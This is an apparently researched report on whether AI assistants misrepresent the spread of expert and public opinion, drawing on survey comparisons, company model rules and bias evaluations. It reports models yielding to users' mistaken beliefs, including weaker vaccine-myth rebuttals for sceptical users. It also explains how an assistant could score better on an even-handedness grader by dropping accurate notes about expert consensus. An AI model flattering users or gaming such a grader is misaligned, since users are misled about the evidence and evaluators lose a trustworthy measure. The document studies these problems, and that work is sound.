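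Questions that presuppose a claim are harder, as the older open models' answers about disputed medical claims showed. OpenAI changed its Model Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The clarification should help with questions such as "How does fluoride cause cancer?" if the assistant recognises that the premise is false.

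All of this depends on whether raters, or a grading model, can tell which answer is right. Anyone can check the shape of the Earth in a minute, but if 80% of specialists hold one view and 20% hold another, a rater who reads a single review article may conclude that the minority view is an error. Similarly, in the spring of 2020, a rater who checked answers against the World Health Organization's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne would have penalised an assistant for saying that some specialists disagreed. Rating that removes myths can therefore also remove real dissent, especially if raters learn to distrust anything that contradicts an official source.

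### Concentration on one answer

The clearest early evidence that post-training can narrow a model's range of answers comes from testing models on public opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to every option with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

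Most of the options form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the comparison has to count a near miss as better than a distant one. For each question the researchers calculated

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answered "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that was certain of the next option, "a fair amount", would score 0.67, and a model that was certain of "not at all" would score 0. The final score is the average over all the questions.

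The base models resembled one another and were closest to the views of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. This may reflect who wrote the web pages they were trained on. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
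| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched all of these groups less well, and the gap was widest for very conservative people and those on low incomes. By ideology and income, it now matched liberals and high earners best. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups it matched best resemble the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. They don't conclude that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

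A model can move closer to liberals than to conservatives and still match liberals less well than before. This happened with text-davinci-003 because it usually gave one option a probability above 99%, while people in any group disagree with one another. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a question with two options. A model that gives the majority option 99% scores 0.61, while a model that gives each option 50%, without using any information about the group, scores 0.90.

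To check this explanation, the researchers shifted each political group's answers towards that group's most common one. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the shifted answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden more than 99% approval, which no large group of Democrats would do.

Feedback training doesn't always have this effect. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models. The companies had also disclosed little about how they built their systems, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than their post-training. All nine models are now several generations old, so these results don't describe current assistants.

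The polls measured public opinion, but the same process could hide a minority view among specialists. Koehler's panel of economists was split almost evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. An assistant that always gave the most common answer would tell every user that a higher minimum wage would have this effect, even though that answer led by only two percentage points. Asking a base model the same question several times could at least show a user that its answers were divided, but an assistant whose answers are concentrated on one view would repeat that view and make it look more certain.

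However, a model answering a multiple-choice question can't describe a division of opinion. An assistant that writes in its own words can answer that economists are split almost evenly, and if raters reward this answer, training will make it more likely. The assistant would then give that answer nearly every time, and it would be accurate. Favouring one answer this strongly erases a minority view only when the answer leaves that view out. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether opinions measured through multiple choice also appear when a model writes freely.

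Asking a model for a different point of view may not restore missing views. When researchers told models to answer as a member of a particular group, most models moved somewhat closer to that group's views. But the improvement was modest, and models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also learn from ratings to agree with the user. If people tend to prefer answers that support what they have just said, training would raise the probability of whichever position the user favours. An assistant that agreed with everyone would, on average, reproduce its users' opinions, regardless of how the specialists were divided.

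Koopman and Zuccon found that some models do yield in this way when users said they believed psychological myths. The medical questions that presupposed a false claim are a related case, because the user implies a belief without stating it.

Sceptical users don't always push a model into false balance. A 2026 experiment tested three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on climate change, vaccines and evolution. The user expressed doubt about the scientific consensus, either in one message or over several. None of the models presented settled science as one view among several. Llama asserted the consensus more strongly as the user's doubts grew, Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral hardly changed.

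Paired comparisons of Llama's answers pointed to a change in position, not just style, 63.6% of the time. Simple classifiers could perfectly separate sceptical prompts from others using internal activations from the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, but reached only 72% in Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed steady because it barely detected the user's doubt, and a more capable model that did detect it might behave differently.

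The resistance was also weaker on some subjects than on others. On vaccines it could reverse, with models rebutting myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. This exception is worrying because users might act on an answer about vaccines sooner than on answers about the other subjects.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. Climate change, vaccines and evolution are among the most discussed scientific subjects, and developers have good reason to prepare models for sceptics on all three. Myths from popular psychology get less attention. A user who claims to believe something also puts a different kind of pressure on the assistant than one who doubts its answer. How often models yield to users probably varies with the subject, the model and the way the question is asked.

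Llama's reaction raises a further problem with treating resistance as success. If an assistant states the consensus more strongly because the user doubts it, the balance it portrays still depends on the user. This does little harm on climate change, where specialists agree almost completely. On a question where a fifth of specialists dissent, the same behaviour would give sceptical users a more one-sided answer than other users get.

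Anthropic wants Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, and it counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. A strict reading of this standard would rule out Qwen's softer tone if that tone suggested more doubt than the model's position did.

### What the companies' rules say about consensus

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI distinguishes factual questions from moral ones. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI asks the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each and to "allocate attention proportionately to their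 level of acceptance and evidential support".

This comes close to a rule about portrayed balance, but it doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Nearly all climate experts accept that warming is mostly human-caused, but only about half of American adults do. An assistant that allocated space by public acceptance would give about half its answer to views that almost no specialist holds. OpenAI's separate rule for factual questions should prevent this on climate change because it depends on scientific support, but it helps less on questions that look political.

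Acceptance and evidence can also conflict. In the 1930s, continental drift had some good evidence but few supporters among geologists. The rule doesn't determine how much space the theory should have received.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. On political and social topics, it wants Claude to stay factually accurate and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

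Under these rules, Claude isn't necessarily making a mistake when it disagrees with most specialists. It may reach a different conclusion from most doctors about whether a treatment works, but the rules on honesty would still require it to report accurately what most doctors think if a user asks. But Claude's judgement of the evidence also comes from training on text. A model that had learned a misleading balance of views from its corpus could mistake it for sound reasoning and treat it as grounds for contradicting the experts.

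Both companies also recognise that an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. Anthropic says Claude should avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users through selective emphasis or by leaving out certain viewpoints. An answer of "No" followed by four paragraphs on tumours in rats could break either rule.

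OpenAI's rules put disputes over values and disputes over facts in separate categories, but many real questions belong to both. In one of its model answers, about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, one paragraph covers fairness and the revenue that higher taxes could bring in, and another covers the risk that they discourage investment and drive wealth abroad. Fairness is a question of values, but economists can study how much investment falls and how much wealth leaves. The model answer presents the second paragraph as the view of opponents and doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for either effect or how many economists expect it.

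OpenAI gave a clear reason for restraint about values in a March 2026 post. If its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That concern doesn't apply to an estimate of how investors respond to a tax. An assistant could describe the research on that as it would any other research, and let the user decide whether the tax is fair.

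Anthropic's wording has a similar gap because it gives the same advice for empirical and moral questions that lack consensus. Equal space may be appropriate for several perspectives on abortion, but it could misrepresent an unsettled empirical question on which specialists are divided 80–20.

These are also defaults. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice, and OpenAI lets users and developers adjust the point of view, with tighter limits in its own ChatGPT. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, so its current wording may differ. Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, which may not always match what they do.

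### What even-handedness tests reward

In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated test of political even-handedness that used thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement, and that the test was published as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against what it called "woke AI". Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for even-handedness than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

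The main grader, which judged pairs of answers, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The two graders therefore used different standards for even-handedness, and Llama 4's score depends partly on which one graded it.

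Equal treatment is a reasonable goal for essays about whether a government should spend more on defence, but a poor one for a factual dispute in which nearly all specialists agree. Suppose one user asks for the case that humans caused most recent warming, and another for the case that natural cycles did. If an assistant wrote both essays well but noted in the second that almost no climate specialist accepts its conclusion, a grader that checked only for equal depth and engagement could mark it down. The assistant would score better if it dropped the note or added an equally discouraging one to the first essay, but either change would make its account of expert opinion worse.

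An assistant can help a user argue a case without endorsing it, so it could score perfectly on such requests and still answer direct questions accurately. An even-handedness score doesn't measure that accuracy, so a developer who optimised for the score alone would have no protection against false balance.

### One base model under three rules

Suppose 80% of specialists on a question hold view A and 20% hold view B. Before reward training, 50% of a model's answers support only A, 20% support only B, 20% support both equally, and 10% report that specialists are divided 80–20. B's average share of the support is therefore 20% + (20% × 0.5) + (10% × 0.2), or 32%.

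A developer trains three copies of this model, each with a grader that applies a different rule. Each grader gives a reward of 2 to the favoured kind of answer and 0 to the others. With more than two possible answers, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the favoured answer's probability increases by a factor of about 55 relative to each of the others.

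| Grader's rule | Favoured answer | How often the assistant gives it | B's average share of support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State only the best-supported position | A alone | 98% | 1% |
| Give competing views equal depth | Equal support | 93% | 48% |
| Follow the division among specialists | 80–20 | 86% | 22% |

The corpus, the base model and the specialists are the same in every row. Training the assistant to give a single position makes it overstate agreement, while training it to cover positions in equal depth makes it overstate dispute.

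Whether it is worse to leave out a minority view or to present an even split depends on the size of the minority. If 2% of specialists hold view B, leaving it out is an error of 2 percentage points, while an even split is an error of 48. If 45% hold it, leaving it out is an error of 45 points, while an even split is an error of 5. The two errors are equal at 25%, so a developer who had to choose between these rules would need at least a rough idea of the expert share for each question.

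The example also shows how easily someone could mistake the effect of the grader's rule for the effect of the corpus. Suppose half of the documents on the question supported B. An assistant trained to give equal depth would portray an almost even split, and the equation B = E + λ(T − E) would give a λ close to 1. That looks like near-perfect copying of the text, but the rule would have produced the even split whatever the documents contained. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher would need to test the base model as well, or compare questions with different text shares.

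The rule that follows the division among specialists comes closest to the truth, but it works only if the grader has the correct figure of 80–20. Without a survey, the grader has to estimate the division. A grading model that estimated 70–30 from the balance of its own training text would reward answers that report 70–30, so the share of text would again determine what the assistant tells users about the experts.

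## How well do assistants match surveys of specialists?

Researchers can directly test whether assistants misrepresent expert opinion by comparing their answers with surveys of specialists. They have done this for economists and philosophers, and something close to it for climate science, but the tasks they gave the models differed. Suppose 70% of specialists hold view A and 30% hold view B. If a user asks the assistant for its own verdict, "A" is a reasonable answer. If the user asks what percentage of specialists hold A, the answer should be 70%. If a researcher asks the assistant to play 100 specialists one at a time, about 70 of them should choose A.

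An assistant can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. If it gave A as its own verdict and as the answer of all 100 simulated specialists, its verdict would be defensible, but the simulation would overstate agreement by 30 points.

### Giving a verdict

The philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which records the positions of 1,785 professional philosophers on 100 questions. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, and they differed from philosophers on some subjects, for example by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal trial that asked five models, "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?"

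Several models can reach the same verdict without making a mistake, since a philosopher also gives only one answer to each question. But their agreement is misleading if a user gets the same answer from three assistants and concludes that philosophers agree.

In a much larger comparison, *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models on 885 questions that the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets had put to panels of leading economists since 2011. Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an "expert academic economist" and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". Each model gave only one answer per question, so the test measures which answer a model chooses, not how well it can reproduce a division of opinion.

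Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economist panel's most common answer on 64.6% of the questions, the highest rate of the 15 models, and Grok 4.1 had the lowest at 45.2%. The economists themselves matched the most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the models did better. Most of the models' misses were small. Depending on the model, 78% to 97% of answers were within one step of the most common one.

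The next table compares all the answers. The economists' percentages leave out the 17.9% of responses that gave no opinion, because the models didn't have that option.

| Answer | Economists | Average of 15 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Gürdal and Torul emphasise that the models almost never chose "Strongly Agree" and chose "Agree" nearly twice as often as the economists did. Much of this difference disappears when we combine the two answers and leave out the economists who gave no opinion. The economists then agreed 56.5% of the time and the models 60.0%. But the models were uncertain roughly half as often as the economists and disagreed noticeably more.

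A model that always gave the panel's most common answer wouldn't match the economists' column, because it would leave out every minority answer. Asking for a single answer therefore explains some of the missing uncertainty. The extra disagreement is harder to explain this way, because always choosing the most common answer would normally make less popular answers rarer.

The researchers suspect that post-training discourages strong answers. To look for suppressed strong answers, they measured how closely each model's written reasons resembled sample justifications for each of the five answers. By this measure, 22.3% of the models' support went to "Strongly Agree". But agreement with the panel's most common answer fell to between 28.5% and 38.3%, so the measure may be adding noise as well as revealing suppressed answers.

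The models' errors grew when economists were divided or uncertain. Each ten-point rise in the share of uncertain economists was associated with an increase in error of about 0.08 steps on the five-point scale. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models do worse where the training text has no unified message. They may be right, but the comparison is also less fair on these questions, because the most common answer may lead by only a few votes. The measures of disagreement and uncertainty, together with the year of the poll, explain only about 9% of the variation in error.

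Models also tended to sound surer than the economists. Their confidence averaged 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.8 for the panel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its stated confidence noticeably on divisive questions, while Grok 4.1 hardly did. An assistant that sounds equally sure about settled and divided questions hides the disagreement among experts, even when its verdict matches the majority's.

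Some of the agreement with the panel may come from published results in the models' training data. Gürdal and Torul compared errors on questions published shortly before and after two models' training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a step after the cutoff, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not change significantly. Two older models are too few for a general conclusion, but the Gemini result is a reason to use surveys that are not in any model's training data.

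### Playing many specialists

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked seven models to answer PhilPapers questions as 277 real philosophers. Each prompt described one philosopher's specialisms, interests and education. The researchers coded the answers from 0 for "Reject" to 1 for "Accept" and calculated how much the answers to each question varied.

The philosophers' answers had an average variance of 0.062, compared with 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.026 for GPT-5.1's. The philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of each of the seven models. Claude gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions. The models therefore overstated agreement among philosophers, although low variance alone doesn't show that they settled on the view most philosophers hold.

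Part of this loss would occur even with a perfect understanding of philosophers, because the prompts don't contain enough information to identify each person's views. If Y is a philosopher's answer and X is the profile in the prompt, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term is the disagreement among philosophers with the same profile, and the second is the variation between profiles. A model that gave its best estimate for each profile would reproduce only the second term. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so the models always gave their most likely answer. They leave open for future work whether sampling would restore some of the variety.

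Always choosing the most likely answer can also exaggerate differences between groups. In the full PhilPapers survey, acceptance of an Aristotelian view of practical reason was 26 percentage points higher among specialists in ancient philosophy than among other philosophers. The models' average gap was 68.9 points. If 56% of the specialists and 30% of the others accepted the view, a model that always chose the most likely answer would have all the specialists accept it and all the others reject it, a gap of 100 points.

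The models also portrayed philosophers of biology as far more likely than other philosophers to hold a biological view of personal identity. The gap averaged about 43 points across four models, although the full survey reported no significant difference. This looks like a stereotype based on the name of the specialism. The 277 philosophers included fewer than five specialists for these comparisons, so the size of the real difference among the 277 is very uncertain.

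Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 to prefer the positions philosophers had actually taken over the opposite positions. The variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, although it became better at reproducing how strongly answers to different questions were related. This is a small, controlled example of how preference training can remove minority views even when the preferred answers come from people who disagree with one another.

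An older comparison shows how similar averages can hide this loss. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The real and simulated respondents rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-3.5 was released before the survey was published, so it is unlikely to have learned the results in training.

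The simulated groups were less inclined than the real ones to think that science describes the world as it is, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. The simulated answers also varied much less. The real answers were often spread across the whole scale or bunched near one end, while GPT-3.5's tended to form a bell shape around the middle of its range. If half of a profession rates a statement 0 and half rates it 100, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 matches the average but misses the disagreement.

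*Prompting for Policy* (2025) used the role task for economic forecasting. GPT-4o played 2,368 people with economics-related backgrounds and forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Its accuracy was close to that of the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters. However, forecasts can match the experts' average accuracy without reproducing how the experts disagreed.

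### Stating how far specialists agree

The task most relevant to portrayed balance, estimating what percentage of specialists hold a view, has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have published a large test comparing models' estimates with survey results. The closest work is on climate science.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates its confidence in many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the ratings from a test set of 300 and asked models to supply them. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) updated the test.

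| Who or what supplied the label | Year published | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4, given four labelled examples | 2023 | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 48.7% |
| A small model trained on the other ClimateX statements | 2025 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 2025 | 89.3% |

Without search, models had improved little in two years. In both rounds they overstated experts' confidence in statements with low or medium labels. This does not by itself show a bias towards certainty, because anyone who is bad at the task will show the same pattern. If we number the levels from 0 to 3, a random guesser averages 1.5 on every kind of statement, which is too high for the low and medium ones and too low for the rest. In 2023, GPT-4's average error when given no examples was close to zero, so it must have understated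 confidence in some of the stronger findings. In 2025, most models did overstate confidence on average. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made its overconfidence worse.

Search produced by far the largest improvement. The IPCC reports are online and give a confidence label in brackets at the end of each statement, so the search probably found many of the labels themselves. When experts have published an assessment, an assistant should look it up, but this result doesn't show how much search would help on a question without one.

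In 2023, GPT-3.5 was about twice as good at distinguishing confidence levels in the report published before its training data ended as in the two published later. It may have recalled the earlier report's labels, but the reports also cover different subjects, and some may be easier to judge. A "high confidence" label doesn't mean that a particular fraction of climate scientists agree, so these results don't measure how accurately the model estimates the share of experts who hold a view.

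Specialists also find it hard to estimate their colleagues' views. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, surveyed philosophers and asked them to predict the results, and the predictions were often quite inaccurate. A philosopher who wrongly believes that most colleagues reject a distinction may say so in an article, and a model trained on that article can learn the mistake as fact. A model could therefore misreport expert opinion even if it learned only from experts.

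*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced language models, about their own views and their guesses about the field's views. The concern was that social media or a few dominant voices might distort researchers' sense of what their colleagues believe. The text-volume hypothesis is a similar idea about language models. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between models and AI researchers on these questions, although the survey would be a good starting point.

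### An audit of medical answers

In a 2026 audit published in BMJ Open, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues looked for false balance in chatbots' medical answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This produced 250 answers.

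Two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional advice to ineffective treatment or harm. The raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but they also scored accuracy and completeness, so the 49.6% is not a rate of false balance.

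The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, most of which asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot that must list several treatments may add weak ones to complete the list. The answers also date from February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* notes that developers have continued to change their chatbots.

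The audit didn't measure what share of specialists held each view, so we can't calculate how far the answers were from expert opinion. It didn't trace the answers to training documents either. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, which would fit the text-volume hypothesis if companies that sell diets and supplements write much of the web's advice about them. But the audit can't rule out that developers trained their models more carefully on vaccines and cancer, where bad advice attracts more attention, or that the questions about nutrition were harder.

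### Why a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause

If an assistant says that 60% of specialists hold a view, but 90% of those surveyed do, the volume of text is only one possible reason for the difference. The same is true of every comparison in this section.

Post-training could have taught the assistant to make answers look balanced, regardless of what was in its training documents. Public opinion is another possible source. If 60% of the public hold the view, the assistant could have absorbed that figure from polls, from ordinary people's writing or from raters who share the public's beliefs. Since ordinary people write much of the web, public opinion and text share will often be similar, and a study that measures only one may mistake the other's influence for its own.

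The survey could also be out of date. Some of the economists' answers in Gürdal and Torul's study are from 2011, while the models learned from text written years later. A model's answer that differs from an old survey answer may be closer to what the same economists think now. A model can also match an old survey but misstate current opinion because specialists have changed their minds, as economic geologists did about the cause of global warming.

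The comparison also depends on how the questions are worded. Specialists who agree that humans contribute to a problem may disagree about whether humans are its main cause. If a researcher compares specialists' answers to one of these questions with the assistant's answer to the other, a correct answer can look wrong. Gürdal and Torul used only one prompt and list this as a limitation.

The models in Freeborn's test preferred vegetarianism, which could be a result of post-training or of the documents they were trained on. Although most people eat meat, those who write about the ethics of eating animals may be unusually likely to object to it, so the documents on the question could favour vegetarianism. We can't tell the cause without counting those documents.

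### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would use many questions on which expert share, text share and public opinion differ. The expert shares should come from a new survey that stays unpublished until the models have answered, so no model can recall the results. A poll with the same wording would measure public opinion. Researchers could measure text share by choosing a model with a public training corpus and using the method that Jia and colleagues applied to medical claims.

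The researchers would then ask for a percentage from the base model and from its post-trained version, with and without retrieval. The base model could continue a sentence such as "The percentage of economists who agree is". If it assigns probability P(x) to each possible percentage x, its average estimate is Σ x P(x). They should also collect verdicts and role-played answers, but analyse them separately, because text share may affect a verdict more than a stated percentage.

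With E and T as before, B as the percentage the model gives and P as the share of the public who hold the view, a simple model of the answer to question i is

B_i = a + w_E E_i + w_T T_i + w_P P_i + e_i

Each of the three weights shows how much B changes when its quantity changes and the other two stay the same. The constant a captures any tendency that is the same for every question, and e_i is the remaining error. An assistant that always answered 50% would have an a of 50 and three weights of zero. If a and w_P are zero and the other two weights add to 1, w_T is the λ in the earlier equation B = E + λ(T − E).

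All the numbers in this illustration are invented, and a and e_i are set to zero to keep it simple.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert share | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Text share | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Public opinion | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Base model's answer | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| Post-trained model's answer | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| Post-trained model's answer with retrieval | 83% | 26% | 67% |

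For the base model, the three questions give

90w_E + 50w_T + 60w_P = 60

20w_E + 60w_T + 40w_P = 48

70w_E + 80w_T + 30w_P = 68

For the base model, the only solution is w_E = 0.2, w_T = 0.6 and w_P = 0.2. The same calculation gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the post-trained model, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 when it also uses retrieval. In this example, text share has the most influence on the base model, while post-training and retrieval bring the answers closer to the experts.

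No single question would have shown this. On question 3, all three answers are within five points of the expert share, so even the base model seems to follow the experts. On question 1, the base model's answer matches public opinion exactly, although text share influences it three times as much as public opinion does.

A real study would need far more than three questions, because three unknown weights can fit almost any three answers perfectly, even random ones. With a hundred questions, researchers could estimate the weights on half and check whether those weights predict the answers to the rest. They could also word each question several ways to see how much the answers change, and add the result of an older survey as a fourth quantity to test for outdated knowledge. For answers that use retrieval, they would also need to measure the balance of the fetched pages.

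Measurement error could easily make text share look less important than it is. A poll of a few thousand people measures public opinion to within a few points, but a sample of 100 documents, like those for the medical claims, measures text share much less precisely. This random error tends to pull the estimated weight on text share towards zero. If public opinion and text share are correlated, some of text share's influence will then be attributed to public opinion. Reading more documents per question would reduce this problem, as would choosing questions on which the public and the web clearly differ.

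Even an accurate weight would only describe a correlation. To test whether the text causes the answers, researchers could train a second copy of the base model with extra documents mixed throughout its corpus, not placed at the end. In the invented example, if the weight is causal, raising the text share on question 1 from 50% to 70% should move the base model's answer by 0.6 × 20, or 12 points, from 60% to 72%. If the answer stayed at 60%, the original weight would have reflected something else that correlates with text share.
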